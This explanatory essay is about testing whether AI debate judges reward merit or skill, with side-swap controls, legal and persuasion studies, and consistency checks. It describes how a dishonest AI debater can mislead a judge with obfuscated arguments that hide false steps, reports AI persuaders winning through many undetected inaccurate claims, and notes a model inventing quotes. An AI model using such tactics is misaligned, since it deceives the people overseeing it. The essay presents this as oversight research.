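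They think the extra text helped because it contained more claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained version made about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also nearly unable to notice falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

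This makes a judge less likely to reward the better position. A model that can produce 37 claims for the congestion charge can presumably produce 37 against it, so it would keep this advantage when the debaters swap sides. An opponent could point out the false claims, but refuting a claim usually takes more words than making it, so an opponent with the same word limit can't answer them all. A tester can count each debater's claims and check whether the debater who makes more of them wins from both sides.

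The AI's lead also varied across the ten issues, from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to the stance and 3.7 among those who were initially fairly favourable, who also had less room to move. The formulas for estimating the skill gap from the ratio of double wins assume that the gap is the same on every question, and these results suggest that it isn't. A gap measured on a handful of other topics could be wrong by a factor of two or more for the topic the council cares about.

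Most of the effect was temporary. When the researchers asked the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. The council could ask any human judges for their verdict again some months after the debate. If the difference between the stronger and the weaker advocate has vanished by then, it probably shouldn't decide whether the city charges its drivers.

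## Evidence from human trials and competitive debates

In a criminal trial, as in a debate, two advocates argue opposing positions before someone who has to decide. A court cannot rerun a trial with a different defence lawyer, or with the defence lawyer and prosecutor swapped. But some courts assign defence lawyers by a rota that ignores the facts of the case, so strong and weak lawyers get similar cases on average. If their clients' outcomes still differ, the lawyers are the likely cause. Comparing these outcomes amounts to a strength swap spread over many cases, in which the lawyer's strength varies but the side is always the defence.

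### Every fifth murder defendant

Philadelphia has had such a rota since April 1993. A clerk logs the people charged with murder who can't afford a lawyer, and every fifth one gets a public defender. Judges appoint private lawyers for the others. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) compared outcomes for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

Many defendants changed lawyers after the first assignment, often because of a conflict of interest. By the formal arraignment, 59% of those first assigned a public defender had one, compared with 16% of the others. The researchers therefore compared outcomes by original assignment and scaled up the difference to account for the switching, a method called instrumental variables. The share with a public defender differed by 44 percentage points between the groups, so each point of difference in outcomes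 implies an effect of about 2.3 points on defendants whose lawyer depended on the rota.

The last column of the table also adjusts for characteristics of the defendant and the case.

| Outcome | Assigned a private lawyer | Assigned a public defender | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −4 points (not significant) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11 points |
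| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years |
| Guilty plea | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21 points |

The paper's headline 19% reduction in murder convictions, equal to 11 percentage points, is uncertain. The raw difference between the groups is not significant. The estimate is only 5 points without the adjustments, and with them the margin of error extends from almost zero to 22 points. The effect on life sentences is much more robust, at 15 points without the adjustments and 16 with them. It implies that for at least about one in six of the defendants whose lawyer depended on the rota, the kind of lawyer determined whether they got a life sentence.

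When the researchers ignored the rota and compared defendants by the lawyer they ended up with, as most earlier studies had done, the effect on murder convictions disappeared and the effect on life sentences fell to 5 points. When clients and lawyers can choose each other, a lawyer's results also reflect which cases that lawyer gets. Similarly, if a tester lets models choose their positions, a model's results also reflect which positions it chose.

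It is unclear how much of the effect came from persuading a judge or jury. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders more often convinced clients to plead guilty to a lesser charge, which spared them a murder conviction and a life sentence. In those cases the lawyer persuaded the client and made a deal with the prosecutor, so no judge or jury had to choose between two arguments. The closest equivalent in a debate is a concession, which a tester would count separately.

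### Lawyers in the same office

The Philadelphia study compares two systems with different pay and staff. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) instead compares 76 public defenders in one office, in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Team leaders assigned lawyers to hearing dates months in advance, and the court later filled those dates with cases as they came in, so nobody choosing the lawyer knew the defendant or the charge. The data cover 11,866 felony cases opened between 2003 and 2005, and the defendants' age, sex and race did not differ significantly from lawyer to lawyer.

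Defendants with a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to serve time than those with a lawyer at the 10th percentile. Overall, 39% of defendants served time. The effect on sentence length is unclear, because the paper gives the gap as 1.2 months in its introduction and 5.8 months in its results.

Some of the 14-point spread may be luck. The lawyers handled an average of about 156 cases each, and even if all 76 were equally good, chance would put about 10 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles of their incarceration rates. The lawyers do differ, since a statistical test firmly rejects equal ability. But if the 14 points come from their raw averages, the true spread after removing chance is probably closer to 10.

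In a later paper, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment*, Abrams and Yoon (2008) report that adding the lawyer's identity to the facts about the case and the defendant doubled the share of variation in sentence length they could explain. That share could still be small if the recorded facts explained little on their own.

Newer evidence from less serious cases shows smaller differences. In Travis County, Texas, the court assigns eligible private lawyers by working through an alphabetical list. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, studied 20,895 misdemeanour charges there, handled by 180 lawyers. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points, compared with an average dismissal rate of 53%. Better lawyers helped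 Black defendants about twice as much as White defendants, and cases with more legal ambiguity drove this difference. In the two-quantity model, too, skill matters most in close cases.

In Las Vegas, clients of a lawyer with ten years' experience got sentences 17% shorter than clients of a first-year lawyer, but in Travis County the better lawyers had less experience and were less likely to have attended a top law school. Credentials are therefore a poor guide to a lawyer's skill, and the same may be true of a model's size or release date, which is a reason to measure the skill gap directly.

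Cutting a lawyer's pay is perhaps the closest legal counterpart to changing a debater's settings without replacing the model. Mikdash and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Landon in which a statewide cut in lawyers' hourly pay was associated with a 5.5% lower chance of dismissal and a 6.5% higher chance of incarceration.

### Two defendants in one case

Codefendants allow a tighter comparison, because they share the crime, the police investigation and most of the witnesses. Anderson and Heaton mention 89 cases with two defendants, one represented by public defenders and the other by an appointed lawyer. The public defenders won full acquittals for 25 clients, and the appointed lawyers won them for 16.

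Each case is a matched pair, so McNemar's test applies, but it requires the number of cases in which only one defendant went free, which can't be worked out from the totals. If no case ended with both going free, the split is 25 to 16, which could easily be chance. If both went free in 11 cases, the split is 14 to 5, which is statistically significant under the mid-p version of the test. The figures also group defendants by the lawyer they ended up with, so some of the difference could come from defendants who switched lawyers.

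Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* studies codefendants in San Francisco, where it was close to random which one got the public defender. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of prison sentences by 10%. Codefendants still differ, since one may have fired the gun while the other drove the car. Each lawyer can also try to blame the other's client.

The defence lawyers in these studies never prosecute, so the studies aren't side swaps and can't show whether the same lawyers would have been as effective at arguing for a conviction.

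### Better advocacy or better evidence

Anderson and Heaton write that under nearly every theory of punishment, the lawyer's effect on the outcome is pure "noise". Cases should be decided on the facts, and in Philadelphia the lawyer evidently mattered too. But a lawyer also affects which facts the court hears.

The researchers interviewed twenty lawyers and judges to find out why the outcomes differed, and concluded that the appointed lawyers prepared less. The appointed lawyers got a flat preparation fee of $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial. Most worked alone and had to ask a judge for money to hire an investigator or an expert. The public defenders had salaries, put two lawyers on every case, and could call on investigators in their own office. They also had a mental health expert examine every client charged with murder.

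Some interviewees thought the appointed lawyers were at least as good as the public defenders in the courtroom. If so, the public defenders' advantage came mainly from their work before trial.

Suppose a public defender's investigator finds a witness who saw the defendant elsewhere, and the jury acquits. An appointed lawyer with no investigator would have missed the witness, and the jury would have convicted. The verdict depends on the lawyer, yet both juries may have weighed the evidence they heard correctly. The statistics would show the same change if the jury had just liked one lawyer better. Skill in advocacy includes finding evidence, so a changed verdict can reflect better information, better persuasion or both.

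The studies have no answer key to help separate these explanations. Fewer murder convictions could mean that fewer innocent people went to prison or that more guilty people avoided it. The trial record doesn't settle the matter either. In a 1984 dissent that Anderson and Heaton quote, Justice Marshall warned that evidence of the harm done by a bad lawyer may be missing from the record because the lawyer was bad. A debate transcript likewise can't show an argument that the weaker model never found.

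### One debate per motion

Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate strong arguments from skilful delivery by analysing transcripts of 118 debates from Intelligence Squared U.S. In this series, two teams of experts argue over a motion before a live audience, which votes before and after the debate. The side that gains more votes wins, so a side can win even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

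A program divided each transcript into topics, about 14 per debate. In a debate on the death penalty, for example, one topic might be the execution of innocent people, which seems to favour abolition however the speakers present it. The model treats each topic as strong or weak for each side. It infers these labels while it learns from past winners how much weight to give features of the language such as pronouns, emotional words, questions and hedges. The researchers tested the model on each debate after training it on the other 117.

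The model with topic strengths picked the winner in 87 debates (73.7%), compared with 78 (66.1%) for a standard classifier that used the same language features without topic strengths. The advantage varied with the model's starting labels, and a version that started from random labels picked 80 winners. Human ratings provide some further support. Three annotators who didn't know the results judged 44.4% of the winners' topics to be strong, compared with 30.1% of the losers', although they often disagreed about individual topics.

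The model's measure of strength depends partly on delivery. In a new debate, it infers a topic's strength only from the speakers' words. It associates strong topics with "we", negative emotion and concrete words, and weak ones with "you" and joyful language, so a speaker could make a weak topic look strong by using the first kind of language. The annotators also read the arguments as the debaters had made them, so delivery could have affected their judgments too. Topic choice reflects both the debater's skill and the strength of the position, since even a skilled debater can only move to a strong topic if the position has one. When winners changed the subject, they moved to a topic that was strong for them 61.4% of the time, compared with 53.6% for losers.

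No analysis of these transcripts can fully separate position advantage from team skill, because the teams debated each motion only once, without swapping sides. Suppose the side in favour had a 73% chance of winning. In the two-quantity model, this could mean that its position had an advantage of 1 and the teams were equally skilled, or that the motion favoured neither side and its team had a skill advantage of 1. If the teams swapped sides, the side in favour would still have a 73% chance in the first case but only a 27% chance in the second.

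The side in favour won 60 of the 118 debates, so the two sides were balanced on average. But the result would look the same if half the motions strongly favoured one side and half strongly favoured the other. A tournament can measure the balance of a single motion if many pairs of teams debate it, with sides drawn by lot. Differences in skill then cancel out on average, and the share of debates won by each side indicates the position advantage, although large differences in skill pull the share towards one half. This takes many debates. With 50, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so a side that won 60% might have had no advantage. The city could use many different pairs of models to estimate in the same way how much the debate on its congestion charge favours one side.

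### What a tester can do that a court can't

The size of the lawyers' effects doesn't apply to model debaters, because it depends on fees, plea bargains and investigators. It is also an average over thousands of cases, while the council wants to know about one question, which models can debate repeatedly on both sides.

A tester can also control the evidence, for example by giving both models the same file of traffic data and cost estimates and allowing no other sources. The tester then compares the flip rate with that of debates in which the models search for themselves. If flips are much rarer with the shared file, much of the stronger model's advantage came from finding evidence. A shared file doesn't remove all of that advantage, because a debater still has to pick out what matters. In the QuALITY debates, for instance, GPT-3.5-Turbo invented quotes despite having the whole story.

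Another option is to give the weaker model a list of the stronger model's points for the charge and have it write its own case from them. If the charge loses when the weaker model works alone but wins when it has the list, and reruns rule out chance, the points it had missed made the difference.

Random assignment is still useful even when reruns are possible. Suppose the council has an archive of old debates, one per question, in which software randomly assigned models to positions. If the stronger model won 60% of them, about 190 debates would give the council an 80% chance of detecting its advantage without running new ones. At the 42% flip rate used earlier, side swaps would need about 75 questions and 150 debates for the same chance. The archive can show that skill affected the verdicts overall, but not which positions would have won whichever model defended them.

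## What a pass and a failure establish

Some bad judges pass the side-swap test, and some good ones fail it. If the side for the charge wins both of the city's debates, the council could therefore be wrong to conclude that its judge weighed the arguments. If the stronger model wins both, the council could also be wrong to conclude that the judge rewards advocacy.

### Three kinds of judge after one pass

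In this example, the city's judge is one of three kinds that the council considers equally likely before the test: one that picks the position with more merit, one that picks the position it already favoured before the debate, or one that picks the more skilful debater. In the table, a pass means that the same position wins both debates. The chances of passing are invented.

| What the verdict follows | Chance of passing | Probability before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
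|---|---|---|---|---|
| The merit of the positions | 0.90 | 33% | 47% | 9% |
| The judge's prior opinion | 0.95 | 33% | 50% | 5% |
| The debaters' skill | 0.05 | 33% | 3% | 86% |

The figures after a pass come from dividing each judge's chance of passing by the sum of all three chances, 1.90. A pass nearly rules out the judge that follows skill, but it can't distinguish between the other two because both would almost always pass.

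More passes don't help show that the judge follows merit, because a judge that weighs arguments will occasionally change its verdict on a close question when one side happens to argue badly, while a judge that follows its prior opinion is less likely to. After 20 passes on 20 different questions, the probability that the judge follows merit would fall to 25%, and the probability that it follows its prior opinion would rise to 75%.

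A pass still has some value to a council that worries about a lobby group using a better model, because even a prejudiced judge can't be won over that way. But if the judge only repeats its earlier opinion, the council could have asked it directly and saved the cost of the debates.

The figure of 0.05 assumes a wide skill gap between the two models. If their skills are so close that a skill-following judge would pass half the time, the probability that the judge is skill-following is still 21% after a pass.

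### Judges that don't need the debate

The easiest way for a judge to pass is to ignore the debaters. A tester can check for this by removing the speeches and asking the judge for a verdict.

Elasky and Nakasako (2026) tested debate on coding problems and visual puzzles that had an answer key. In one format, two debaters running on the same model each proposed a solution and argued for it. A weaker model judged, and it could accept both solutions or reject both. When the judge saw the solutions without the speeches, its accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every condition.

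The debaters' speeches did affect the judge's verdicts, even though this result makes it look as if the judge ignored them. Adding the debate changed 21% of the verdicts, and 76% of those changes hurt accuracy, which is roughly one verdict in six overall. Much of the lost accuracy came from rounds in which both solutions were wrong. On the coding problems, with GPT-5-mini debating and GPT-5-nano judging, the judge was right in 11% of such rounds after a debate, compared with 62% when the same two debaters argued without answering each other. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

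The council's judge can't reject both positions. If charging drivers and doing nothing are both bad policies, one of them can still win both debates, and the pass would not be evidence for or against a third policy that nobody defended.

In later experiments, some judges did benefit from the speeches. One model proposed a solution and another, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports gains over a single advocate for three of five debater-judge pairings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and found gains for five of eight. They score judges by macro-F1, which weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally and has a maximum of 1. With Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro on logic puzzles, the score was 0.72 when the judge saw only the solution and 0.91 after a full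 debate. With gpt-oss-20B judging gpt-oss-120B on mathematics, it was 0.75 in both conditions.

The gains required a critic clearly stronger than the judge and a judge that checked the critic's claims. In the pairings that didn't benefit, the judge checked much less often once a critic was added. But even a judge that benefits may rely heavily on the critic. As judge, Qwen3.5-35B had a recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of this gap comes from rubber-stamping, though they note that the questions a good critic gets wrong are probably harder.

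A judge that does well in this format could fail a side swap. The critic is free to say what it thinks, so it is reasonable to trust a capable one. In a side swap, the tester assigns the positions, so the better model's support for the charge is not evidence for it. A judge that still trusts the better model will side with that model whichever position it is given. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* warns that its conditions for success don't apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned positions.

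### Judges that start with an opinion

A judge can also read every argument and keep its initial opinion. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues asked judges for their opinions before and after each debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated specific claims within ten scientific and technological topics. In one experiment, the researchers gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, a true or false general belief about the topic. A false belief might be that supersonic airliners never existed, which makes it easier to accept the claim that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research.

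The debate moved each judge slightly further towards the belief it already had. Accuracy rose from 91.4% before the debate to 93.4% after it when the judge's belief was true, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false.

Both judges would have looked very reliable in a consistency test. They read each debate in two orders, so the judge that was right in 8.1% of readings must have picked the false statement both times in at least about 84% of debates. By the same arithmetic, the judge with the true belief picked the true statement both times in at least about 87%. Yet the two judges disagreed in at least 85% of readings. A side swap would probably have given similar results, because both debaters were the same model and swapping them would have amounted to rerunning the debate.

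Some of the judge's resistance to changing its answer may come from the prompt, which told it to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Other models responded differently. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given false beliefs, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to only 20.2%. Adding more copies of the same judge is unlikely to help, since enlarging panels of Claude Sonnet 4 from three copies to seven made no significant difference to accuracy.

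People seem less fixed in their views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judge debates between two copies of GPT-4o on factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% in the mainstream group and from 62.0% to 69.0% among the sceptics. The judges changed about a quarter of their answers during a debate.

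But the two groups started only about two points apart, so their general beliefs can't have had much influence on these claims. A judge's confidence in the specific answer is a better guide to how a convinced judge would behave. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, 62% of those with low confidence switched to the right one, compared with 33% of those with high confidence. A council member who has campaigned against road pricing for years is presumably closer to the high-confidence judges.

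Recruiting judges with opposite opinions still makes a pass more informative. If people who favoured the charge and people who opposed it reach the same verdict, and reach it again when the debaters swap sides, prior opinion can't be the whole explanation. If each group keeps its own view, both groups pass, but the council learns only what they already thought, which a survey could have shown.

### Positions that sound better than they are

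Some positions are easier to defend for reasons unrelated to merit. Drivers can easily picture what a congestion charge would cost them, while the benefit is a slightly lower risk of asthma spread over thousands of people who will never know they avoided it. A judge may therefore find the case against the charge more vivid, whichever model presents it. Swapping sides does not remove this effect, which becomes part of the position advantage.

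Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, saw something similar in debates between people at OpenAI in 2019. Their questions came from a book of physics puzzles. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. When the dishonest debater set the framework and the honest one could only attack it, the honest side did worse than when the roles were reversed. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were not reliable.

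The researchers responded by making the format symmetrical. Both debaters wrote at the same time, had to make a constructive case, and could attack the other's case. The city can do the same by requiring the opponent of the charge to defend a specific alternative, such as keeping the roads free and spending the camera budget on buses. Otherwise the opponent only has to point out visible faults in the other side's plan.

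If the charge keeps winning against skilled opponents who have had every chance to expose its appeal as superficial, this counts in its favour. It doesn't prove the charge right, though one could object that, on a contested question, a position that keeps sounding better under attack is better. The physics puzzles had correct answers, and the more appealing argument was sometimes wrong. Nothing suggests that judges become better at resisting such arguments when there is no answer key.

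A pass can also result from a belief or blind spot that the debaters and the judge share. If neither debater thinks of the strongest objection to the charge, it is missing from both debates, and a judge from the same model family is less likely to supply it. Elasky and colleagues, who always took the critic and the judge from one family, acknowledge that the two may fail in the same ways. Using different families reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same material.

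### How far a pass extends

A verdict that passes at one skill gap may fail at a larger one, because in the two-quantity model a larger gap can outweigh the same position advantage. A pass with two closely matched models therefore doesn't show that the verdict would hold against a much more persuasive opponent, such as a model released the following year.

It also holds for the standard that the judge applied. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) had an empiricist agent and a supernaturalist agent debate whether free will exists, while an adjudicator agent scored every challenge and reply. All three ran on OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers ran ten five-round debates under each of three standards. When the adjudicator scored the arguments on logic alone, or on logic and ethics together, the empiricist came out ahead because the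 supernaturalist's claims could not meet demands for testable evidence. When it scored only on duty-based ethics, the supernaturalist came out ahead with similar arguments.

The reversal isn't surprising, because ethics alone is a strange standard for a question about what exists, and ten debates per standard is a small sample. But the city's question does depend on ethical standards. A judge that adds up costs and benefits across all residents might favour the charge in both debates, while a judge that gives priority to the poorest commuters might reject it in both, and both judges would pass. The tester can give the same transcripts to judges with different instructions and report which verdicts depend on the standard, so that the council can choose between the standards.

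### When a good judge fails

A side swap between a strong and a weak model deliberately breaks the original proposal's assumption that the debaters are about equally capable. A defender of debate can therefore reply that a failure shows only the undisputed point that unequal debates are unreliable.

A judge whose verdict changes in a strength-swap test may not have made a mistake. The stronger model may raise a point that the weaker one missed, for example that the city's buses are already full. Both verdicts may then be reasonable given what the judge had heard.

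The consultancy sessions of Rahman and colleagues show how much a missing opponent can matter. In 140 sessions, a judge who had started with the right answer heard only an advocate for the wrong one, and 51% of these judges switched to it. In the debates, where someone also argued for the right answer, 12% to 20% of the judges who had started right switched to the wrong answer, depending on how confident they had been. The judges came from the same pool in both cases, so much of the difference probably comes from what they heard.

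The reply to this defence is that a tester can't guarantee equal debaters on the question at hand. Suppose two models have the same overall rating, but their skill gap varies from question to question, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. If the gap is normally distributed, one model or the other will be ahead by more than 1 on about a third of the questions, a lead large enough to overturn a modest position advantage.

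Using two copies of one model as debaters removes any difference in skill, but their shared beliefs, or a concession, can still tilt the debate towards one side. A side swap can't detect this, because exchanging identical copies just reruns the debate. To find out whether the verdict depends on the quality of advocacy, a tester still has to vary the strength of the debater on one side.

A failure is stronger evidence about the pairing of debaters than about debate in general. The council shouldn't act on a verdict that depended on which model defended which side. It can rerun the debate with better-matched debaters. If the verdict is then the same whichever of them defends the charge, the mismatch probably caused the first failure.

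### Arguments too large to check

Debates between equals can fail too. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe a strategy that often worked for the dishonest side in their human debates. They call it the obfuscated-arguments problem. The dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false, so the honest debater can only say there must be a mistake somewhere.

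They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography that is known to have prime factors, although nobody has published them. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano consider this example too simple to fool a real judge, who could see that one side's argument depends on an unusually hard problem. They found no such sign in the arguments they built for their physics questions.

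Their recipe begins with an answer that the debater has to defend. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and help support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports it with further claims chosen the same way. After enough repetitions, the argument is likely to rest on several plausible falsehoods, and even the debater can't tell which claims are false.

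An honest argument and a dishonest one can look almost the same to the judge. If an honest argument has 30 steps, all necessary, and the judge is 99% sure of each independently of the others, the judge can be only about 74% sure of the whole. If a dishonest argument of the same length has one false step, checking five steps at random would find it one time in six. The rest of the time, every step the judge checks is correct, as it would be in an honest argument.

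Side swaps don't reliably expose this. If the case for the charge rests on a traffic model with hundreds of assumptions and the case against it doesn't, whichever debater defends the charge can use the complicated argument. The charge would then win both debates before a judge who trusts unrefuted arguments and lose both before a judge who distrusts complexity, so both judges would pass. Widening the skill gap may not help either, because the stronger model may also be unable to find the flaw.

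*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* traces the problem to length. Reasoning that is short in a form an AI can judge may be far too long to write out in steps a person can judge, so the debaters have to pick a path through it. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, theorists have since designed prover-estimator debate, a protocol meant to reduce the risk. A tester using ordinary debates can at least ask both sides for arguments short enough to check completely, although some good arguments will be too long.

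### Other tests without an answer key

Software engineers face a similar difficulty, called the test oracle problem, when nobody knows what a program's correct output should be. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online version of the paper that proposed the method, describes running the program again on a related input and checking whether the two outputs are consistent. For example, if every street is two-way, a route planner should find the same shortest distance from the station to the museum as it does for the return trip. A tester can notice a mismatch without knowing the true distance.

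A side swap works the same way, and warnings from the software literature apply to it. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) points out that a good relation must be correct and also able to detect faulty behaviour. A planner that reports five kilometres for every journey would satisfy the two-way rule. Similarly, a faulty judge could pass a side swap with equally skilled debaters. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) deals with the opposite problem of working out whether a broken relation indicates a fault in the program.

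*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the idea to AI systems whose answers people can't verify. A tester starts from a rule that the true answers must satisfy. For example, a forecasting model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which. Finding no violations proves very little, because consistent answers can all be wrong and the tester can try only some of the possible inputs.

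Chess experiments show that a system can fail such tests occasionally and still be very good. Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human, by rotating or mirroring boards in ways that cannot affect who should win. They then looked for changes in its evaluation, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The evaluation changed by more than 0.05 on 20.2% of 200,000 positions, but by more than 0.5 on only 0.09%. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times more of them than random sampling did. The size and frequency of failures therefore matter, as does how hard the tester looked for them. A judge that passes on randomly selected motions might fail on motions chosen to exploit its weaknesses.

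Leela sees the whole board before and after the rotation, so a changed evaluation has to be its own mistake. A debate judge, unlike Leela, sees only what the debaters have written. One of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, but each may have been the best that a judge could reach from the transcript, as in the example of the full buses. A flip proves an error somewhere in the process, but it may have come from a debater who left something out.

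### Controls that make a pass informative

A judge that never changes its verdict will always pass a test that only checks whether two verdicts match. The remedy is to add tests in which a good judge should change its verdict, and to confirm that a judge known to side with the more skilled debater would have failed.

| Control | Judge that follows merit | Judge that follows its prior opinion | Judge that follows skill |
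|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the debate | Verdict differs on some questions | Verdict stays the same | Verdict often differs |
| Plant a decisive fact against the winning position | Verdict changes | Verdict usually stays the same | Verdict changes only if the fact makes that debater more persuasive |
| Widen the skill gap | Verdict mostly stays the same | Verdict stays the same | Flips become more frequent |

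Of these, removing the transcript takes the least effort. The tester asks the judge for its verdict on each question several times before it reads anything. Suppose the same position wins both debates on 140 of 200 questions, and the judge already favoured that position on 120 of them. Those 120 don't prove prejudice, since the judge may have been right from the start, but they give little evidence of whether it takes the arguments into account. The other 20 are more informative, because the debates changed the judge's verdict to the same position whichever model defended it. These changes aren't necessarily improvements, and most of the changes that Elasky and Nakasako recorded were for the worse.

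To plant a decisive fact, the tester invents a city and gives both debaters a file about it. One version of the file includes a court ruling that the city has no power to charge drivers, and the other leaves it out. The judge decides whether the city should introduce the charge now. With the ruling in the file, the judge should reject the charge in both debates, even when the weaker model has to present the ruling. If adding the ruling doesn't change the verdict, the tester should check whether the debater mentioned it before blaming the judge. The tester should also plant facts that favour the charge, in case the judge tends to reject it whatever the facts.

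Fluri and colleagues ran a related test by asking GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions. Adding crimes to a defendant's record should never improve the defendant's chances, but sometimes it did. A model that refused bail to everybody would pass this test, because the rule doesn't require the decision to change. Planting a fact strong enough that the verdict has to change is a stricter test. But a judge may respond to a planted court ruling and still miss subtler evidence, so it is worth trying progressively weaker facts, down to ones that should only tip a close case.

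Widening the skill gap step by step, as in a strength swap, makes the test harder to pass. The tester reports the largest gap at which the verdict stayed the same. It also helps to show the same transcripts to a second judge, who is told to pick the better debater and disregard the merits of the positions. This requires no new debates. If the second judge also names the same position in most pairs, the gap is too small to reveal a judge who follows skill, and the original pass is little evidence that the first judge did not.

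Suppose the tester in the earlier illustration adds a control after the pass by planting a decisive fact, and the verdict changes as it should. If a merit-following judge changes its verdict correctly with probability 0.90, a judge with a fixed opinion with probability 0.20, and a skill-following judge with probability 0.50, the probability that the verdict follows merit rises from 47% to 79%, while the probability that it follows prior opinion falls from 50% to 19%. These inputs are invented, like the first set, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on their exact values. The control helps because merit-following judges and judges with fixed opinions respond differently to the planted fact, whereas both would pass the side swap.

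None of these controls fully accounts for a position that is easier to make appealing. A judge can listen to the debate, respond to a court ruling, resist a much stronger debater, and still prefer the side with the more vivid examples. To estimate how often this happens, the tester has to go back to questions with known answers and check the same judge's accuracy on some where the wrong answer is more appealing.
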